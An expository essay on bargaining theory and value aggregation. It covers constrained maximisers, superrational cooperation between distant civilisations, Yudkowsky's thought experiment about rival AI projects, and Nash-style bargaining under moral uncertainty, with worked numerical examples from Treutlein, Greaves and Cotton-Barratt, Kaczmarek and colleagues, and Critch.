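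Constrained maximisation goes further than superrationality, and the difference shows when the players move in turn. Suppose the paperclip maximiser sees humanity cooperate first. Its own choice can no longer be evidence about humanity's, so parallel reasoning gives it no reason to cooperate, and it defects to get three paperclips. A constrained maximiser would still cooperate and accept two, so humanity could safely go first if it knew it faced one.

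Whether constrained maximisers do better than unconstrained ones depends on that knowledge. Suppose half of all agents are constrained maximisers, and that when two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 90 per cent of the time and otherwise both defect. Unconstrained agents always defect, but fool a constrained one into cooperating 20 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, a constrained maximiser averages 1.35 and an unconstrained one 1.2. If unconstrained agents succeed 40 per cent of the time, the averages become 1.25 and 1.4, so the unconstrained agents do better. A paperclip maximiser from another dimension has no reputation, so people would have to inspect how it works. They would also have to make their own intentions readable to it, which is hard for a species of several billion.

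If an agreement can be enforced, the two sides can cooperate without being similar or able to read each other's dispositions. In the paperclip game, a side always gains exactly one unit by defecting, which is a billion lives for the humans and one paperclip for the agent. Yudkowsky's set-up has no enforcer, but one who could impose a larger loss on a defector would make cooperating the better choice even for a causal decision theorist.

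### An enforcer still needs terms

A procedure that carries out a combined plan for everyone would be an enforcer of this kind, but the parties would still disagree about terms. Suppose a machine controls substance S and can bring about any result in the table, or a lottery among them. Humanity could propose a coin toss between joint cooperation and humanity taking everything, which would save 2.5 billion people on average and give the maximiser an average of one paperclip, no worse than under joint defection. The maximiser could propose the reverse, with an average of 2.5 paperclips and one billion lives saved. There are countless deals between these two proposals, which differ by 1.5 billion expected lives. Nash's rule, with joint defection as the baseline, gives two billion lives and two paperclips, but both sides would have to accept the rule first.

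*Coalition Dynamics as Morality* (2017) argues that, in one sense, the true prisoner's dilemma is impossible between ideal agents. They would work out the Nash bargaining solution "or something like it" from the payoff table, then rewrite their own utility functions so that each cared about the other. Suppose humanity and the paperclip maximiser both came to value a billion lives and a paperclip equally. Joint cooperation would then be worth 4 to each, one-sided defection 3, and joint defection 2. Each would do better to cooperate whatever the other did, so neither would need to monitor the other.

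But humanity and the maximiser would first have to decide whether to rewrite their values. If only humanity did, it would cooperate, the maximiser would defect, and nobody would be saved. If neither did, both would defect. This choice therefore has the same payoffs as the original dilemma. Ideal agents escape it only if they can check each other's values, as Gauthier requires, or if they reason so similarly that each can count on the other to choose the same way, as Hofstadter requires.

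*Coalition Dynamics as Morality* leaves open which formal model of bargaining is right. It mentions both Nash's solution and the Shapley value, which rewards the members of a group according to what they contribute. It also warns that members may leave a coalition if they can foresee that it will sacrifice them for a larger total. The group might then have to maximise average utility only to the extent that everyone still has reason to stay. Two ideal reasoners could agree that they ought to bargain but disagree about which of these rules to use.

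Rationality alone may be unable to choose an agreement for them. *Morals From Rationality Alone?* (Messina and Wiens, 2020) examines the philosopher Michael Moehler's attempt to derive a rule for deep moral conflicts from self-interest. Moehler's rule first secures each side's basic needs, where the disputed goods allow it, and then divides the rest according to bargaining power, much as Nash's solution does. He argues that people who prefer peace on nearly any terms to violence would all settle on this rule. Messina and Wiens rebuild the argument as a repeated game and find that it needs assumptions beyond ordinary instrumental rationality. One would expect this, since people who prefer nearly any agreement to a fight have a reason to agree but no particular reason to agree on Moehler's rule.

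### Before anyone has built the procedure

People who can build a procedure for combining values could design it to serve everyone or only themselves. The procedure can't enforce an agreement about its own design, so the same dilemma arises when people design it. Yudkowsky discusses this problem in his 2004 paper on CEV, using a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers.

People had asked Eliezer Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI. He first answered that it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, because the programmers would fail at the technical problems. He worried more about well-funded academic and corporate researchers, who he thought were more likely to fail this way first. He then imagined al-Qaeda programmers brilliant enough to solve those problems and cautious enough to doubt themselves. They would still have al-Qaeda's morals and want to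 destroy Israel and the United States, but they would also be afraid of ruining the future of Islam through some error they couldn't see.

One of the programmers asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence, so that even he would not ruin that future. A colleague suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and implement it. Others object that he would never take this advice, and might misread the book if he did. To persuade him, they would need advice that he would want them to follow too. Yudkowsky, casting himself as that man, asks what he would tell the terrorists to do and resolves to do it himself. Each side ends up advising the other to extrapolate the whole world's values, because neither could persuade the other to include only one side's.

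Yudkowsky answers a purely selfish objector, Dennis, in a similar way. Dennis thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky deletes an adviser's name from any advice before considering it, so a selfish adviser can't recommend himself. The best general policy left to recommend is to ignore people like Dennis.

Yudkowsky then asks whether projects this cautious would have anything left to fight over. He says he doesn't know. He thinks the projects could agree not to care as long as nobody knows, since a determined altruist "can always find a way to cooperate on the Prisoner's Dilemma".

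A simple model with invented numbers can test this. Two rival AI projects are equally likely to finish first, and the winner decides the future. Each values a future under its rival's beliefs at 0. It values a future under everyone's extrapolated values at 0.8, because it expects extrapolation to show that its own beliefs are largely right. A confident project values a future under its own present beliefs at 1, while a cautious project values it at only 0.7 because those beliefs may be mistaken.

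| What the projects build | Payoff to a confident project | Payoff to a cautious project |
|---|---|---|
| Both build for everyone | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| It builds for itself, its rival for everyone | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| It builds for everyone, its rival for itself | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both build for themselves | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Two confident projects face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by building for itself whatever its rival does, although both would prefer 0.8 to 0.5. A cautious project does better by building for everyone whatever its rival does, so it faces no dilemma. In Yudkowsky's story, then, moral caution leads a project to build for everyone by changing its payoffs.

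Yudkowsky's own later example suggests that altruism alone would not be enough to secure cooperation, since the people tempted to defect against the paperclip maximiser are trying to save lives. A programmer who believes that billions of souls depend on the victory of Islam is also a determined altruist in his own view, and the stronger his altruism, the stronger his reason to build an AI for Islam alone. "Always" is therefore too strong, because a determined altruist can always cooperate himself but can't always get his opponent to do so.

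The agreement between cautious projects also depends on their not knowing how the extrapolation will turn out. The terrorists in the story notice that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, and ask for a longer extrapolation, far enough, they think, for everyone to accept Islam. An atheist may accept the same extrapolation because he expects the opposite result, and at least one of them must be wrong. Yudkowsky discusses letting a person he calls the Last Judge look at the predicted outcome before the AI acts and either approve it or stop it. He would advise the terrorists to put many safeguards around this step, because he would not want them to discover that everyone ends up an atheist and be tempted to meddle. If such a discovery lowered the value of the shared outcome from 0.8 to 0.2 for a cautious project, that project would prefer even an open race, worth 0.35, to joint cooperation.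 Two projects that wanted their agreement to last after such a discovery would need some way to inspect each other's work or enforce the agreement.

### Civilisations that can never meet

Oesterheld considers agents who, unlike programmers on Earth, can't visit each other's offices or appeal to a government. He starts from the view that the universe is probably vast, with many civilisations too far apart ever to affect one another. Some of their members presumably think about cooperation much as some people do. If these agents care about what happens elsewhere, they are playing something like the donation game, except that the payoffs are progress towards their moral aims instead of money.

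Someone who wants only to reduce suffering may live where little suffering is left. She can produce one more unit of value by her own standards, or 100 units for distant agents who also care about art, science and flourishing societies. Far away, an agent who cares about art lives among endless interesting things and a great deal of neglected suffering. If the two think alike, each one's decision to serve the other's values is evidence that the other will do the same, though neither will ever find out whether the other did.

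The argument requires less correlation between agents' choices when more agents take part. In Hofstadter's game with 20 participants, cooperating is worthwhile if it raises the probability of each other person's cooperation by 13 percentage points. With 2,000 participants, an increase of about an eighth of a percentage point would be enough. Oesterheld argues that a superrational agent should also benefit cooperators who can do nothing for her, because her choice correlates with those of agents who can benefit her but whom she can't reach.

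Cooperation also requires distant agents to care about what happens here, which excludes Yudkowsky's maximiser, since it values paperclips only in its own universe. People must also have some idea of what distant agents value, and Oesterheld looks for clues in evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution. He expects superrationality to matter little between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about how others will behave. Between civilisations, it would favour moral pluralism and reflection over campaigning for one's own values, because distant agents who reason the same way would be campaigning for theirs.

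Oesterheld argues that to get all the gains from compromise, every cooperator should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with weights that give each cooperator equal gains. This still requires comparing gains between agents whose utilities have no common scale.

### Treutlein's model

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats the choice of weights as a bargaining problem. The cooperators in the model do not negotiate, but they still have to arrive at the same compromise. If a rule has simple axioms, distant reasoners may find it too.

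Each player in the model is a universe with a civilisation in it. A player's type consists of its values and what it can do to promote the values of each type, including its own. Every civilisation knows its own type but not the others'. All of them start from the same probabilities over types and update on learning their own. In most of the results, a player's utility is the sum of what happens in each universe, which leaves out anyone who cares about average well-being across all of them. For a civilisation of type t, the expected utility is then

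u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t)

where n is the number of universes, p(t′ | t) is the probability it assigns to another civilisation's being of type t′, and u(t′, t) is what a civilisation of type t′ does for the values of type t. The sum runs over all types.

If n is large, the first term hardly matters, because what a civilisation gives up in its own universe is trivial compared with what happens in all the others. The main loss from a compromise is that other civilisations with the same values will make the same concessions. A type gains if the help it expects from other types is worth more to it than what it loses through these concessions.

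One of Treutlein's examples has two equally common types of civilisation. A civilisation that cooperates produces 2 units for each type, and one that defects produces 3 for its own type and none for the other. If all civilisations make the same choice and there is only one other civilisation, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 4.5. With ten others, cooperating is worth 22 and defecting 18. In that case, cooperating loses a civilisation 1 unit from its own production and 5 from the about five others that share its values, but gains it 10 from the remaining five.

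Treutlein also proves that when players' options vary smoothly, an outcome can be Pareto-optimal only if everyone maximises the same weighted sum. If two players used different weights, each could give up something the other valued more, and both would gain. In a simpler example with two known players, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's values adds 1 to her utility. Spending z units in one place on Bob's values adds √(2z) to his, so the first units add the most. If each spends only on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.16. Under Nash's rule, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob about 3.85. Bob gains even though he spends more on Alice's values than on his own, because the first units Alice spends on his values add more to his utility than the last units he was spending on them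 himself.

Treutlein objects to setting the weights by normalisation because this can leave a party worse off than without a deal. He prefers Nash's solution, partly as a Schelling point, meaning an answer that people who can't communicate choose because each expects the others to find it obvious. He notes that literature searches on models of the bargaining process turned up more than ten times as many papers for Nash's solution as for Kalai and Smorodinsky's. He concedes that Nash's fame and earlier publication may explain this, which makes the result weak evidence of what agents in another galaxy would find obvious.

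Treutlein's model uses dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn in which each player judges an action by what the others would probably do given that action. In an ordinary equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its action while the others' actions stay fixed, which under Treutlein's assumptions means that every civilisation serves only its own values. Joint cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium, but Treutlein proves that so can any outcome that every type likes at least as much as the ordinary equilibrium. These outcomes include Nash's solution and countless others. Parallel reasoning can therefore support an agreement without an enforcer, but neither parallel reasoning nor an enforcer determines the terms.

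The gains depend on how common a civilisation thinks other values are. The table uses Treutlein's formulas for two types in mirror-image positions and shows each type's gain over what it would get if everyone served only their own values. The logarithmic column assumes a billion units of resources.

| Chance that another civilisation has the other type's values | Gain if utility is the square root of resources | Gain if utility is logarithmic |
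|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root utilities, the gains shrink because a civilisation expects fewer partners and because each partner does less for it under the compromise. Treutlein credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing this "double decrease". With logarithmic utilities, the gains fall more slowly, because even a small share of a partner's resources is worth a lot. A civilisation that thinks most others share its values may therefore gain almost nothing from the scheme, or a fair amount, depending on how quickly its returns diminish.

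### What the model leaves unsolved

Because the civilisations don't negotiate, there is no failed negotiation to use as a baseline, and Treutlein has to stipulate one. The obvious choice is a world in which every civilisation serves only its own values, but some groups may then prefer to make a separate deal. Suppose one type of civilisation wants planets covered in factories, another wants cities, and a third wants planets left empty. By helping each other, the first two might build on far more planets than they would separately, leaving the third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. A compromise that protected the third might give the first two less than their own deal would. Treutlein shows that in some cases no outcome is both stable against such deals and at least as good for everyone as this baseline. He takes this as a strong argument against the baseline and suggests an alternative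 that guarantees stability.

His simplifying assumptions create other difficulties. He assumes that civilisations start from the same probabilities, and if they don't, the gains might shrink or the analysis might fail. The model has finitely many agents, but a universe large enough for the argument may well be infinite. The model also leaves out uncertainty about which bargaining rule the others will use, which could matter a great deal because so many compromises can be equilibria.

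The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to work out what one's own decision implies about a distant stranger's. A civilisation can't settle this before choosing, because the stranger is trying to work out the same thing about it, and if either commits to responding in a certain way, that may change what the other should conclude. Treutlein thinks people can still improve their guesses by reasoning about what similar agents would believe and by imagining how they would bargain. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, thought that earlier writing had underemphasised the problem, and connected it with his doubts that the idea has practical implications for humans.

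## Two moral theories dividing one person's money

A person torn between conflicting moral theories knows what each recommends and controls all the resources, so she doesn't have to guess how strangers reason, as civilisations that can never meet must. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) imagine Jane, who plans to give away her fortune. One moral theory recommends spending it on deworming pills for distant children, another recommends supporting local soup kitchens, and after many sleepless nights she still can't choose between them.

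Kaczmarek and colleagues think Jane should split the money in proportion to her credence in each theory, which is how likely she thinks it is to be right. If she has 60 per cent credence in the first theory, deworming gets 60 per cent of the money. Some large donors already do something similar. Open Philanthropy, which makes grants for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, spreads their money across several "worldviews" that differ on moral and factual questions.

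Under the most popular theory of moral uncertainty, Jane should instead maximise expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness under a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for it according to that theory, and its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by her credence in each. Suppose a dollar for deworming is worth five for soup kitchens under the first theory, the ratio is reversed under the second, and the two scales are comparable. If her credence is 60 per cent in the first theory and 40 per cent in the second, every dollar she moves to deworming raises the average. She should therefore give all her money to deworming, and this would hold even if her credence in the first theory were only 51 per cent.

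### Credences as bargaining weights

Bargaining offers a way to recover the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat each moral theory as a player whose utility function also ranks gambles, and they count lotteries among the options. They then apply the weighted version of Nash's rule, with the person's credences as the weights. For two theories, it picks the option that maximises

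(u₁ − d₁)^p × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − p)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the option's values under the two theories, d₁ and d₂ are the baseline's values, and p is the credence in the first theory.

If Jane gives a fraction x of her money to deworming, we can set the scales so that the result is worth x on the first theory and 1 − x on the second. With a baseline of zero for both, the rule maximises x^p × (1 − x)^(1 − p). The slope of this product's logarithm is p/x − (1 − p)/(1 − x), which is zero when x = p. If Jane has 60 per cent credence in the first theory, she therefore gives 60 per cent of her money to deworming.

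Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove a more general result for choices between two options, each favoured by one theory. If the baseline for each theory is the value it assigns to the option it ranks lower, the bargaining solution is equivalent to a lottery in which each theory's preferred option is chosen with a probability equal to the person's credence in that theory. Other baselines can shift the solution towards the option preferred by the theory with less to lose if bargaining fails, sometimes until that option is certain to be chosen.

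A third option that both theories rate highly makes a compromise more likely. If the options are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), and the baseline is zero for both theories, the rule picks the third for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7.

Because of the exponents, it also doesn't matter how finely a person divides her theories. Two identical copies of a theory with 30 per cent credence each have the same influence as one theory with 60 per cent, because the exponents add. If she instead followed the most probable theory, with 60 per cent credence in one theory and 40 per cent in its rival, she would switch to the rival on noticing that the first theory had two equally likely versions.

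### What failure would mean for Jane

There is no actual negotiation between Jane's theories, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also have to stipulate a baseline. They consider the worst available result for each theory, the random-dictator baseline, and something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. They would choose whichever one makes the rule give good advice.

The table applies their rule to Jane, using the five-to-one values above. In the second column, the baseline for each theory is the split of the money it considers worst. In the third, the baseline is no donation at all, which both theories consider worse than giving to the wrong charity.

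| Credence in the deworming theory | Deworming's share, worst-split baseline | Deworming's share, no-donation baseline | Deworming's share, highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | any |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 100% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

If the baseline is no donation, giving all the money to deworming is still an improvement according to the soup-kitchen theory, so that theory has a weaker bargaining position. Once Jane's credence in the deworming theory passes five sixths, she gives all the money to deworming. The proportional split therefore depends on a particular baseline as well as on weighting the theories by credence.

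The worst-option baseline also has a flaw, which appears in another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples. Abdullah runs a grant programme and is unsure whether to count the welfare of all sentient creatures or only of humans. He receives four applications.

| Application | Value if all sentient creatures count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
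| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he gives the two theories equal credence. Without the rat experiment, the worst values, which serve as baselines, are 10 and 0, and the rule picks the disease programme. The rat experiment lowers the first baseline to −50. The gains from cash are then 60 and 10, with a product of 600, compared with 585 for the disease programme, so the rule now picks cash. The rat experiment changes the result even though neither theory would fund it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest looking for the worst values only among Pareto-optimal options, which excludes the rat experiment.

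### Bargaining compared with averaging

Unlike averaging, bargaining does not require a common scale for the theories' values. Such a scale may not exist for a theory of absolute prohibitions and a theory that ranks outcomes by total welfare.

Bargaining also gives less power to unlikely theories with enormous stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing but knows that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time. If she averages across theories, even a tiny credence that insects suffer can commit nearly all her time and money to them. Bargaining would usually give that theory only a small influence, but not always. Suppose a theory with 99 per cent credence loses 1 unit if it is overruled, and would lose another 100 units if bargaining failed. If failure is no worse for its rival than being overruled, the weighted rule lets the rival decide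 everything with only 1 per cent credence, because the first theory would lose so much more if bargaining failed.

The two approaches also treat moral risk differently. Maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains, so the rule favours moderate gains for every theory. Suppose Jane gives two theories equal credence, and one policy is worth 2 to the first and 1 to the second. Under another policy, a fair coin decides which theory gets the 2 and which gets the 1, so each gets 1.5 on average. Averaging ranks the two policies equally, while the weighted rule, with a baseline of zero, scores the coin policy 1.5 and the first policy 1.41.

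The bargain reproduces the amount people want Jane to give to each cause, but it doesn't fully capture why they want her to split the money. If both theories have linear values, a 60–40 split has the same expected value under each theory as a lottery that gives one cause the whole fortune at 60–40 odds, so the rule ranks them equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a donation would be just as happy to gamble with all of it. If the values have diminishing returns, splitting beats the lottery, but averaging can then justify some splitting too.

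In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to a version of averaging that first rescales the theories' values. The published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which of the two is better.

### Deciding one thing at a time

Part of their hesitation comes from a case where the answer depends on how many decisions the theories bargain over at once. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The utilitarian value comes first in each cell.

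| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction work | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Fund homeless support | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny takes the decisions separately, the rule requires her to toss a fair coin for each, which is worth 0 on average under both theories. If she takes them together, she lets the two die and funds the extinction work, which is worth 9 under both. She then follows common-sense morality on killing, which matters far more than the donation under that theory, and utilitarianism on the money.

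Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this a problem of small worlds. In principle, Jenny should bargain over every choice she will ever make, but nobody can do that, and any smaller set of choices looks arbitrary. Averaging avoids this problem if the theories treat the issues as separable and Jenny keeps the same exchange rate between the theories.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person should bargain over the plans she is capable of deciding on now. Jenny can settle both matters in one decision, so she should. This gives a sensible answer in her case, but it makes the treatment of each theory depend on timing and foresight. If Jenny learned about the $1 million only after the first decision, she would already have tossed a coin to decide whether to kill someone.

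### Giving each theory its own money

Kaczmarek and colleagues make a larger change to the baseline. In their "moral marketplace", each theory owns a share of Jane's money equal to her credence in it, which it can spend as it likes or use to make contracts with other theories. The baseline is the outcome if each theory spends its share on its favourite cause. The ordinary Nash rule, without exponents, divides any gains from a contract. Jane's two theories have nothing to trade, so she splits her money in proportion to her credences.

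In their next example, trade does help. Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which considers creating anyone gravely wrong. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or malaria nets. Each theory values giving all the money to its favourite programme at 10, to its rival's at −10, and to the nets at 3. If each theory controls half the money, they face this game, with the utilitarian value first:

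| | Anti-natalism funds nets | Anti-natalism funds contraception |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism funds nets | 3, 3 | −3.5, 6.5 |
| Utilitarianism funds fertility treatment | 6.5, −3.5 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Jane spends each theory's half separately, the two programmes cancel out and she has wasted her savings. But only Jane controls the money, so she can enforce any contract between the theories. Under Nash's rule, all the money goes to the nets.

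Unequal credences lead to a partial deal. Suppose Jane has 70 per cent credence in utilitarianism. Giving everything to the nets is then unacceptable to utilitarianism, because it is worth only 3 and the baseline is worth 4. The marketplace rule gives about 66 per cent of the money to the nets and the rest to fertility treatment.

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022), an earlier paper for the Happier Lives Institute, suggests that a theory with £1,000 might refuse any compromise with an opposing theory that has £1, and accept that the opponent will offset a little of its spending. This is too pessimistic if the theories can make partial deals. Each could move £1 to a cause they both like, and both would gain because those two pounds would otherwise cancel out.

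Dropping the exponents makes the result depend on how Jane counts her theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues do not discuss this problem, and they consider the difference from the weighted rule unimportant for their purposes. If Jane divides her 70 per cent credence in utilitarianism between two versions that agree about everything in this case, each side still controls the same amount of money, but the product includes the utilitarian gain twice, and the nets' share falls from 66 to 59 per cent. Using credences to set the exponents as well as the endowments would solve this problem.

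The marketplace protects better against extreme theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a charity that claims to save souls from eternal damnation. Someone with almost no faith in the religion behind it allocates almost none of her money to that theory, however many lives a soul is worth under it.

Kaczmarek and colleagues also argue that the marketplace keeps morality from becoming too demanding. George has saved a few thousand dollars for a car, and a charity asks him to use the money to save a child's life. He mostly believes common-sense morality, which permits either choice, but gives some credence to the philosopher Peter Singer's view that he must donate. Donating can't be wrong under either theory, so if George averages them, he should donate everything. In the marketplace, no contract would improve the outcome by the standards of common-sense morality, so Kaczmarek and colleagues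 stipulate that George may either donate that theory's share of the money or spend it on the car. But donating everything is better by Singer's standards and no worse by those of common sense, so buying the car is not Pareto-optimal, and George is free to buy it only because they waive this condition of Nash's.

### Choices that cannot be divided

Money suits this approach because Jane can divide it. Plant separates cases with divisible resources from those without, then considers how the theories' priorities are related. If the theories share the same priorities, no bargain is necessary. If their priorities conflict, a trade may be possible. If the priorities are unrelated, as with poverty relief and preventing extinction, each theory's share can go to its own priority. Indivisible resources can't be split this way, so acting on one theory's priority means giving up the other's.

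One of Plant's indivisible cases is a choice between factory-farmed meat and a salad. The person has 40 per cent credence in a theory on which eating the meat is seriously wrong and 60 per cent in a theory that permits both, and she would prefer the meat. Serving 60 per cent of a portion of meat would satisfy nobody, and a lottery would ignore how much more is at stake under the first theory. Plant suggests a trade over time, in which she eats the salad now and does more charity work later, if the second theory favours that. This works only if there will be a later decision to trade.

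For a single decision, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in that theory. The theories can make contracts before the draw. In one example, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals in it but drowns the others, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. One theory counts all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. A fair lottery over which shaft to block is worth 15 to the first theory and 7.5 to the second. Blocking neither is worth 18 and 9, so both theories would agree to block neither. Kaczmarek and colleagues list slightly lower values for this option, 16 and 8, which lead to the same choice.

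No such deal is available in a trolley case where pushing George onto the tracks would save two strangers. Under the lottery, a person with 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires pushing him would have a 10 per cent chance of doing so. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They offer an alternative rule, under which the person does whatever the lottery would most probably have selected. This rule saves George, but in a single choice between two options with no deal available, it means following the more probable theory however much is at stake for the other, so the meat-eater would order the meat.

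### From credences to people

The arithmetic for Jane's theories also works for many people's extrapolated values. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025), which studies how to combine a society's moral views for use by artificial agents, treats the credence in a theory as the share of people who support it. Under Nash's rule, this weighting follows from treating people equally. If 70 people hold one set of values and 30 hold another, multiplying the gains of all 100 gives the same result as raising the two systems' gains to the powers 0.7 and 0.3 and multiplying them. In the fertility example, if those 100 people controlled equal shares of the money, the nets would get 58 per cent. Applying the unweighted rule to the two moral systems, regardless of how many people hold each, would give the nets 66 per cent.

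A procedure for combining extrapolated values would face the same questions about the baseline and about which decisions to combine. A sufficiently capable AI might handle the second question better than Jenny can, because it could bargain over far more of the future at once.

But the weights no longer represent how probable a theory is. Heiyau gives the theory about insects little influence because she thinks it is probably false. If 1 per cent of people hold an unusual set of values, those people certainly exist, and each has as strong a claim to be counted as anyone else. The best argument for averaging also no longer applies. Its defenders say that people should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, but a procedure that is already given everyone's values has no uncertainty of that kind to average over, so adding up people's utilities would need a different defence.

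Jane can also reject a recommendation that seems wrong to her, as the people who propose these models do when they choose between baselines and lottery rules. When the parties are different people, no single person has that role. If a designer adjusts the baseline until the result looks right, the designer's own moral system determines how much the others get. Losing also has different consequences between people, because an anti-natalist, unlike Jane's anti-natalism, can resent a bad bargain or refuse to honour it.

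Jane thinks that one of her theories may be true, which gives her a reason to study further before she donates. Plant admits that bargaining may not account for this. He imagines a philanthropist with credences of 40 and 60 per cent in two theories who expects more study to bring both to 50. The study would shift resources from one theory to the other. The numbers are odd, since someone who expects to end up at 50 per cent should arguably be there already. But the difficulty is real, because Jane is uncertain and has something to learn, whereas the bargainers are certain of their own theories.

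Extrapolation is supposed to have done that studying already, so people who still disagree afterwards may simply want different things. Jane knows that if she splits her fortune and either theory is right, part of the money goes to the wrong charity, whereas two people who want different things can divide a fortune without either share being a mistake.

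## Adding up rescaled utilities instead of bargaining

The main alternative to bargaining is to put all the parties' extrapolated utilities on one scale and pick the outcome with the largest total. This method needs a defence that doesn't rest on moral uncertainty, and the economist John Harsanyi supplied one by showing that adding utilities follows from two conditions that most people would probably accept at first sight.

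### Harsanyi's theorem

The first condition is that the combined ranking treats gambles as a rational individual would, so a coin toss between two outcomes is worth the average of the two. The second is that if every party likes one gamble at least as much as another, the combined ranking places it at least as high. In Treutlein's version, any ranking that meets both conditions amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with no negative weights.

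If all the parties are indifferent between two gambles, the second condition, applied in both directions, requires the combined ranking to treat the gambles as equal. The combined ranking therefore depends only on the parties' utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each party the average of its utilities for them. By the first condition, the combined value of the toss is the average of the combined values of the two outcomes. Apart from an added constant, only a weighted sum of the parties' utilities has this property for every gamble.

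Nash's rule breaks the first condition. In the juice example, it ranks a coin toss between orange and apple above either juice, whereas an individual who valued two drinks equally would have no reason to prefer a coin toss between them. An equal-weight sum ranks all three options equally. Anyone who thinks the toss is fairer than giving Ann her orange juice has to deny that a fair procedure should rank gambles as an individual does, and denying that seems reasonable.

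Someone who accepts both conditions still doesn't know what to do, because neither the theorem nor the parties' preferences determine the weights.

### Choosing a bargain means choosing weights

Bargaining doesn't avoid the weights either. Suppose we plot every outcome as a point, with A's utility on one axis and B's on the other. If lotteries are available, the points fill a region with no dents. A Pareto-optimal outcome lies on the region's upper right edge, and some straight line touches the edge there without cutting into the region. The line's slope gives a pair of weights for which that outcome has the largest weighted sum. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves this for a machine that two parties build to act for both.

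When A and B share a stock of resources and both have a baseline of zero, Nash's rule gives A two thirds. The same split maximises x + 1.15√(1 − x), where x is A's share, so recommending it amounts to counting a unit of B's utility as worth 1.15 units of A's. If B's baseline rises to 0.5, that weight becomes 1.54. The weights are inversely proportional to the parties' gains, so they depend on the baseline and on what the other party wants. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* calls the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions "collective normalisations" for this reason. An individual normalisation scales each utility function independently of the others.

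Weights don't always determine a bargain. If two people divide a sum of money and each values every dollar equally, the one with the larger weight gets everything. If the weights are equal, every split has the same total, so a 60–40 split ties with giving all the money to either person. Critch suggests breaking the tie by altering the utility functions very slightly so that one outcome has the highest total, but someone still has to choose which outcome that should be.

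### Parties who expect different things

Fixed weights can also leave both parties worse off, by their own estimates, if they disagree about facts. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20, and no cake 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. They could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects 27, compared with 20 from splitting it equally.

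A robot that applies the same weights whatever it sees can't carry out this agreement. If Alice's weight is between a third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake, and otherwise it gives the whole cake to one of them. Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal machine must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine then observes. If the weights start out equal, seeing a red cake makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's, so she gets the whole cake.

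The arithmetic is the same as for updating beliefs on evidence. The machine acts as if a hidden coin flip had decided both whose beliefs about the world are correct and whose utility function it should serve. Each observation is evidence about the coin flip, so a party that predicts well gains influence over the machine's goals. That is an odd way to treat moral systems, because a wrong prediction doesn't show that a party's values are wrong. In another of Critch's examples, Alice is 90 per cent sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80 per cent sure that they won't. If they don't appear, Bob's values count for eight times as much as hers.

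Extrapolation should remove most of the need for this. If the parties share beliefs, Critch's result reduces to Harsanyi's, with fixed weights. Alice and Bob find their bet attractive only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the chance of red. Whatever that chance is, their expected utilities from the bet add up to 30, whereas sharing gives them a total of 40. If both came to think red and green equally likely, the bet would be worth only 15 to each, and both would rather share. A designer who wants to act on people's informed wishes therefore has good reason to correct their beliefs before setting weights.

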